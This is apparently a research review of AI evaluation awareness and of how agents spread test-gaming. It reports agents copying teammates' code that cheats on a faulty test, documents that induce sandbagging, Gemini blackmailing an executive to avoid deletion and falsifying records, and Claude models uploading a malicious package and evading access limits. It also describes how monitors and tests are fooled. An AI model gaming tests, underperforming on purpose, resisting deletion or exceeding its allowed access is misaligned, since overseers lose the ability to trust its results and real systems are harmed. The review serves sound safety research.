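Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct solution that failed the test. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

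Agents in teams could open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw accepted code that cheated, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That difference probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats came from live teammates, so agents that saw none may have been working on problems where cheating was less tempting. The 7% is also an imperfect baseline, because the team instructions explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. The effect was still large in a later experiment, in which Vaid planted the teammates' submissions and varied only how many were accepted cheats. Going from none to one raised cheating from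 44% to 96%.

Several comparisons suggest that recognizing the author was unnecessary:

- **No author:** showing single agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.
- **Own work or a teammate's:** all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt.
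- **Different models:** with one accepted cheat in the file, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%.

One result is consistent with recognition. Agents copied cheats written by real agents much more often than cheats written by the experimenters, in 48 of 84 cases compared with 11 of 84. The agents may have responded to a familiar style, or the experimenters' code may have been less convincing. Testing cheats written by several other models would help separate these explanations.

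In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code instead of copying the text, so a search for identical passages would not have revealed the influence.

Cheats could spread even after being rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. The rejection label had some effect, but agents could still learn from the code how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass.

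Notes from a copy influenced agents much less than their own conversation did. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

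### Why runs with a shared writable place are not independent

Separate runs of one model are normally statistically independent, so once we know the model's success rate, the result of one run doesn't help us predict the next. This is no longer true when all the agents can write to the same place, because one agent's success, mistake or misconduct can then change what happens in other runs, even if every agent has its own machine.

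Suppose an agent working alone solves a task 5% of the time. Evaluators start 20 runs, one after another. Any agent that solves the task posts the answer, and every later agent finds and uses it. Run number k then fails only if all of the first k agents would have failed on their own, so its chance of success is

1 − 0.95^k

The rate is 5% for the first run, 40% for the tenth and 64% for the twentieth. The average over all 20 runs is 39%, almost eight times the rate for an agent working alone.

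The results will also look more certain than they are. If the first success comes in run 9, then runs 9 to 20 all succeed and the evaluators count 12 successes in 20. The usual formula for independent runs gives a success rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 81%, far above the true rate of 5%. Only the first nine runs test an agent working alone, and one success in nine attempts is compatible with rates from under 1% to over 30%.

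Real traces are rarely this effective, and some lower the success rate, for example by spreading a wrong answer. But collusion.wiki reports that agents used the German wiki to exchange solutions to their web research tasks.

Rates of misconduct can also depend on what earlier agents left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs in the AISI test (3%), apparently the run in which it used the account left by a Mythos 5 agent. Without the account, the figure might have been zero. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may also have depended on what earlier agents had left, so they should not count as nine independent decisions to break the rules.

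If agents influence each other, the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of separate groups than on the number of agents. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbors were also linked to each other. The comparison between these two types of network rests on at most 12 networks, so the difference is less convincing than it would be with thousands of independent agents. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

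Evaluators can prevent the problem by blocking outside writes or giving each run a private copy of the services it needs. AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges. When agents need live internet access, evaluators can at least record when each run starts and check whether success or misconduct becomes more common over time. They can also repeat some later runs without access to anything earlier agents wrote. If the success rate falls, the earlier traces were probably helping.

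## Tests and monitors that assume the agent does not know

A safety test shows how an agent will behave in real use only if the agent can't tell the test from real use, or acts the same way in both. Similarly, if an agent behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, its good behavior under monitoring predicts little about what it does unobserved.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can matter even when it is mistaken. An agent that suspects a test everywhere can't tell tests from real use, so its test results may still predict its behavior in real use. But it may do real damage while believing that nothing around it is real.

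### Telling a test from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness by asking nine frontier models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC (guessing scores 0.5) was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

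Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 models, 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models tested each scored higher than older models from the same company.

These scores also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. When six models judged one another's transcripts of real use, every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Using real transcripts from Claude would therefore make tests seem easier to spot than using ones from Gemini. The judges rated transcripts from their own model family almost the same as those from other families, so they don't seem to treat their own family's writing as a sign of real use.

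Whether a model says it is in a test also depends on how the question is worded. On two sets of coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind a conversation, but did so about 90% of the time when asked where the same conversation came from. Both answers can be reasonable for a benchmark built from real work, so there may be no single answer to whether the model knows it is in a test.

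Some tasks look like tests even in realistic surroundings. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code for their simulated AI company, then compared the resulting transcripts with real ones from AISI staff. When the simulated agent did ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at picking the simulated transcript from a pair, and the best was right 62% of the time. But all the models they compared judged the scenarios with an opportunity for sabotage to be more test-like than real use.

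How often a model mentions tests is a poor measure of how well it can spot them. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36% of cases when it could reason first, and the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. But when asked directly, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling sabotage scenarios from real use.

A model can also distinguish tests from real use internally without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the activations of six open-weight models to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to behave differently under oversight. The model mentioned being in a test in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 6% to 23% for the untrained version. When researchers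 asked, however, it was more likely to call an episode a test if the episode had included a cue that someone was watching.

### Documents that change what an agent expects from a test

An agent may form its beliefs about a test from files it happens to read. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave agents a simulated file system with a set of questions and a document about the test. According to the document, developers would remove some of the model's abilities if it scored low (in the control version) or high (in the other versions).

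A plain warning about high scores had almost no effect. Chaudhary then had Claude Opus 4 rewrite it for up to ten rounds to make models do worse. The rewrites included invented technical findings and testimony from models that had supposedly lost their abilities. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 98% to 4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from nearly 100% to 27%. On programming problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy hardly changed.

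The control document also described a test. The documents differed in the consequence of a high score and in how alarming the warning was, so the experiment mainly shows that files can change what an agent expects a test to lead to. Chaudhary instead interprets the result as heightened evaluation awareness.

In another experiment, Chaudhary replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning from the control version, which restored the right answer in 99.3% of cases. This is weaker evidence about the cause than it appears, because the replacement reasoning may have supplied the answer. It came from runs in which the model had answered correctly. All of the tested models are also old.

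### Does the belief change what the model does?

In some experiments, a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Anthropic used a technique called steering to push Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations away from stated awareness of being evaluated. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to encourage it. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a similar result from tests for scheming, where reasoning about being in a test can reduce covert actions and removing such reasoning can increase them.

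However, steering changes more than one belief, so the added misbehavior could be a side effect. Researchers can test steering more cleanly on a model they have trained to react to evaluations, because they know how it should react. One such model writes type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, in evaluations but not in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that steering this model toward "real use" made it write fewer type hints. This shows that steering can work, but not that ordinary models have a similar habit.

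Anthropic's audits suggest that its newest models act on suspicions of a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company used interpretability tools to look for cases where a model internally treats a situation as a test and this affects a real choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked so often about being in a test.

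Other experiments found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which compliance differed between the two settings by more than 1% in only five of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added statements of awareness to the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models, or removed them, and found that the statements had a limited effect.

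In 2026, researchers rebuilt Apollo Research's scheming tests. They told each agent in a memo that it was either in an evaluation or in production, and compared how often agents took covert actions, such as disabling oversight, in the two conditions. In almost every comparison, the difference was within a few percentage points of zero. The largest difference, for Claude Opus, came from five runs per condition and did not reappear.

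The researchers came to distrust their detectors. OpenAI's o1 had seemed to misbehave 40 percentage points more often when it thought it was in production, but the scoring program had counted an empty file as a violation before the agent had done anything. The difference disappeared once the researchers fixed this error. Of the 712 runs it affected, 676 were false positives.

Another detector counted only covert actions, so it missed a model's open objections. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that a harmful successor was about to be deployed. The detector found covert actions in 12% of runs, but when the researchers classified every kind of response, they found that Opus had responded in all 60 runs, mostly by objecting openly. Such a detector would therefore also miss a model that objects more openly when it suspects a test.

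With the memo, models mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 60% to 87% of runs, but the memo may not have convinced them that they were in production. If they suspected a test in both conditions, they had little reason to behave differently in one than in the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these labels don't change behavior than that models behave the same whether or not they believe they are being tested.

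### What the model thinks the test is for

Google DeepMind found that Gemini doesn't always behave better when it recognizes a test, although evaluators often worry that models will. The company ran Gemini through three published sets of scenarios. Depending on the scenario, it could falsify records to pass an audit, blackmail an executive to avoid deletion, or read a secret number that it was supposed to find by guessing. A language model judge read Gemini's full reasoning and looked for clear signs that Gemini thought the scenario was staged.

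Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in those runs as overall, but its behavior varied widely with how it interpreted the scenario. It behaved better than usual when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation in which it should play along. In one run it called the situation "a classic puzzle setup" and concluded that the solution was blackmail.

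These are correlations, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. Gemini might first lean toward an unethical action and then describe the situation as a puzzle. In some confused cases, it also recognized an ethics test and manipulated the data anyway.

OpenAI has more direct evidence that a model's interpretation of the test matters. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable production situations. In both, an agent on a long task ran into a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests, so the tests understated their safety.

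Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents knew about the test. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it an objective for the evaluation substantially improved its performance if the objective was correct and substantially lowered its performance if the objective was wrong. The gap between tests and production was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong.

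This would explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model starts half of its runs by thinking "this is a safety test" and the other half by thinking "this is a puzzle". If its rate of misconduct falls by 10 points in one group and rises by 10 points in the other, the average rate stays the same, even though the model acts on its belief in every run.

A test's objective may influence a model's behavior because training rewarded the model for satisfying whatever graded its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) measures this by teaching a model that its grader prefers one thing while its users or developers prefer another, then checking whose preference it follows. The conflict is necessary because a model taught only that its grader prefers a certain coding style may infer that users prefer it too. The researchers instill these beliefs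 by training the model further on invented documents, so they don't have to hide the test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions more often chose what they thought the grader would reward. Such a model will be cautious if it thinks a safety test rewards caution, but it may cheat if it thinks the test rewards clever solutions. The result doesn't show that released models behave this way, because they also go through safety training.

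### Taking the real world for a test

An agent can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on servers through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around access restrictions, and used link shorteners to escape limits on a tool. The websites involved were real, and government agencies ran some of them. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description.

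An action like this doesn't reveal what the model believed. It may have thought the police form was part of a test, or it may never have considered whether it was.

Anthropic had looked into the question in September, after more serious incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic had taken such statements at face value in July, but withdrew that interpretation after the longer investigation.

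The investigators showed other instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The instances answered "real" for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first comes from answers to a direct question and the second from unprompted remarks. But the investigators also paused the original transcript at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers shortly after deciding to upload the package, and in about 15% by action 250.

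Some doubt was reasonable, given what the prompt had told the model. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, so the odds are 99 to 1. If each sign that the internet is real is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, three independent signs change the odds to 99 to 125, and the agent should think it 56% likely that the internet is real. Mythos 5 saw many more than three signs, but they weren't independent, since a sufficiently elaborate simulation would produce them all, and an agent can protect almost any belief by imagining a more elaborate simulation.

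Changing what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings did little to change its actions. The investigators edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, to make the internet look more real. The model then raised the possibility that the target was real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. It abandoned the original route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

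Momentum seems to explain part of this. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs when a user's message reminded it to attack only the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Recognizing that a target is real doesn't always stop an agent from attacking it, either. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 understood that its target was a real company but mistakenly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made Opus much less likely to go ahead.

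### Test awareness as a leak

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, treats evaluation awareness as a leak of information, which he calls regime leakage. The regime is either evaluation or deployment. The agent sees only the full history of its interaction and chooses an action. If that history contains clues to the regime, the agent can behave well in one regime and badly in the other.

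The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about the regime. It is zero if Z has the same distribution in both. If every action has a loss between 0 and B, the difference Δ between the average loss in evaluation and in deployment satisfies

Δ ≤ B · √(2 · I(Z; R))

The proof has two main steps. First, the agent's action can't carry more information about the regime than the history it is based on, so I(A; R) ≤ I(Z; R). Second, if the action carries little information about the regime, the agent must act in nearly the same way in both regimes.

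For example, suppose both regimes are equally likely and the agent's only clue is a signal that is right with probability p. Then I(Z; R) = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), in nats. The largest possible difference is (2p − 1) · B, which occurs if the agent behaves perfectly when the signal indicates a test and as badly as possible otherwise.

| How often the clue is right | Information (nats) | Limit from the theorem | Largest possible difference |
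|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.20 B | 0.20 B |
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.51 B | 0.50 B |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.86 B | 0.80 B |
| 99% | 0.637 | 1.13 B | 0.98 B |

The limit is useful when the clue is weak. If the clue is right 99% of the time, the limit is higher than B and rules nothing out. It is only an upper limit, so an agent that knows exactly where it is may still behave the same everywhere.

The theorem also requires an action to have the same loss in both regimes, although Santos-Grueiro's definition lets the loss depend on the regime. Deleting a database might cause no loss in a sandbox and a loss of B in reality. An agent that can't tell the two apart, as a valid test requires, would delete it equally often in both. No information about the regime would leak, but the agent could destroy a real database because it doesn't know the database is real, and the losses could differ by as much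 as B. The theorem therefore limits differences in an agent's behavior better than differences in the harm it causes.

Santos-Grueiro's proposed remedy is to train models to ignore the regime. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to guess the regime from the model's last layer, while the model learns to do its task and make the probe fail. The model minimizes

L_task − λ · L_probe

where L_task is its error on the task, L_probe is the probe's error, and λ sets how much weight the model gives to hiding the regime.

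In the experiments, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned three artificial behaviors: agreeing with a flat-earther but not with a scientist, writing insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year, and revealing a secret only in debug mode. The training could suppress all three without reducing performance on the measured task. But in one case, the probe's accuracy fell to chance well before the bad behavior stopped, and in another, the behavior stopped while the probe could still detect the regime. More pressure sometimes brought the behavior back.

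Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes such behavior harder to implement but can't guarantee its removal. The problems were also easier than real evaluation awareness because each had one explicit cue, whereas real tests differ from real use in many small ways.

### Hiding the test, changing the model or relying on neither

Evaluators can try to hide the test by removing names, addresses and other clues from the agent's surroundings. As AISI's sandbox experiment showed, this takes constant work, and an emptied machine can look suspicious too. In tests that continue a prepared transcript, the inserted messages may also reveal the test. Evaluators who try to hide a test are also tempted to make false statements about the environment. The models in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents had been told that they had no internet access, which gave them an excuse for ignoring the evidence.

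Making the test resemble real use is more promising. Evaluators can copy the software that people use, as Souly and colleagues did, or replace the last reply in a real conversation with one from the tested model. The second method leaves traces of the original model in the rest of the conversation. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages, the original model still influenced how test-like the conversation seemed.

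Realism is hardest to achieve in the situations that evaluators most want to test. Google DeepMind reports that models rarely do anything surprising unless the scenario contains drama or some other unnatural element. Souly and colleagues point out that a suspicious task isn't always a problem, because the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. That holds only if the agent will meet such tasks in real use, and in the same proportions. More realistic simulations also make it easier for an agent to dismiss the real world as another simulation.

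Evaluators can also reduce the model's awareness through steering or regime-blind training instead of changing the test. This requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators often lack. Google DeepMind also notes that if a well-behaved model misbehaves after steering, the result is worth reporting even if the steering may have caused it, whereas improvement in a badly behaved model is only weak evidence that it would behave well in use. An agent that couldn't distinguish a simulation from reality also couldn't take more care when real people could get hurt.

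Some safeguards, such as network isolation, work even if the agent knows about them. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. However, isolation prevents evaluators from testing tasks that need live internet access. Reviewing a patch in a fresh conversation also seems to need little secrecy, since telling models that they had written the patch barely changed their ratings.

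Anthropic has also built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If the agent behaves better because it knows about the classifier, the safeguard has worked, though the same change would invalidate a test of how the agent behaves when unobserved. The classifier can stop only what it detects, and every false alarm ends a legitimate task.

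A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The new live monitors reliably caught such behavior, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reviewed the agents' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

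Blocking harmful actions also doesn't show evaluators what the agent would do without the safeguard. They could learn this without relying on secrecy by using contrastive beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did. But this requires training altered copies of the model, and the result is informative only if the training changes the copies' beliefs without changing their other behavior. Evaluators can also state the test's objective correctly in some runs and wrongly in others, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This takes much less work and shows how far the agent's behavior depends on what it thinks the evaluators want, but not how it would behave if it thought nobody was evaluating it.
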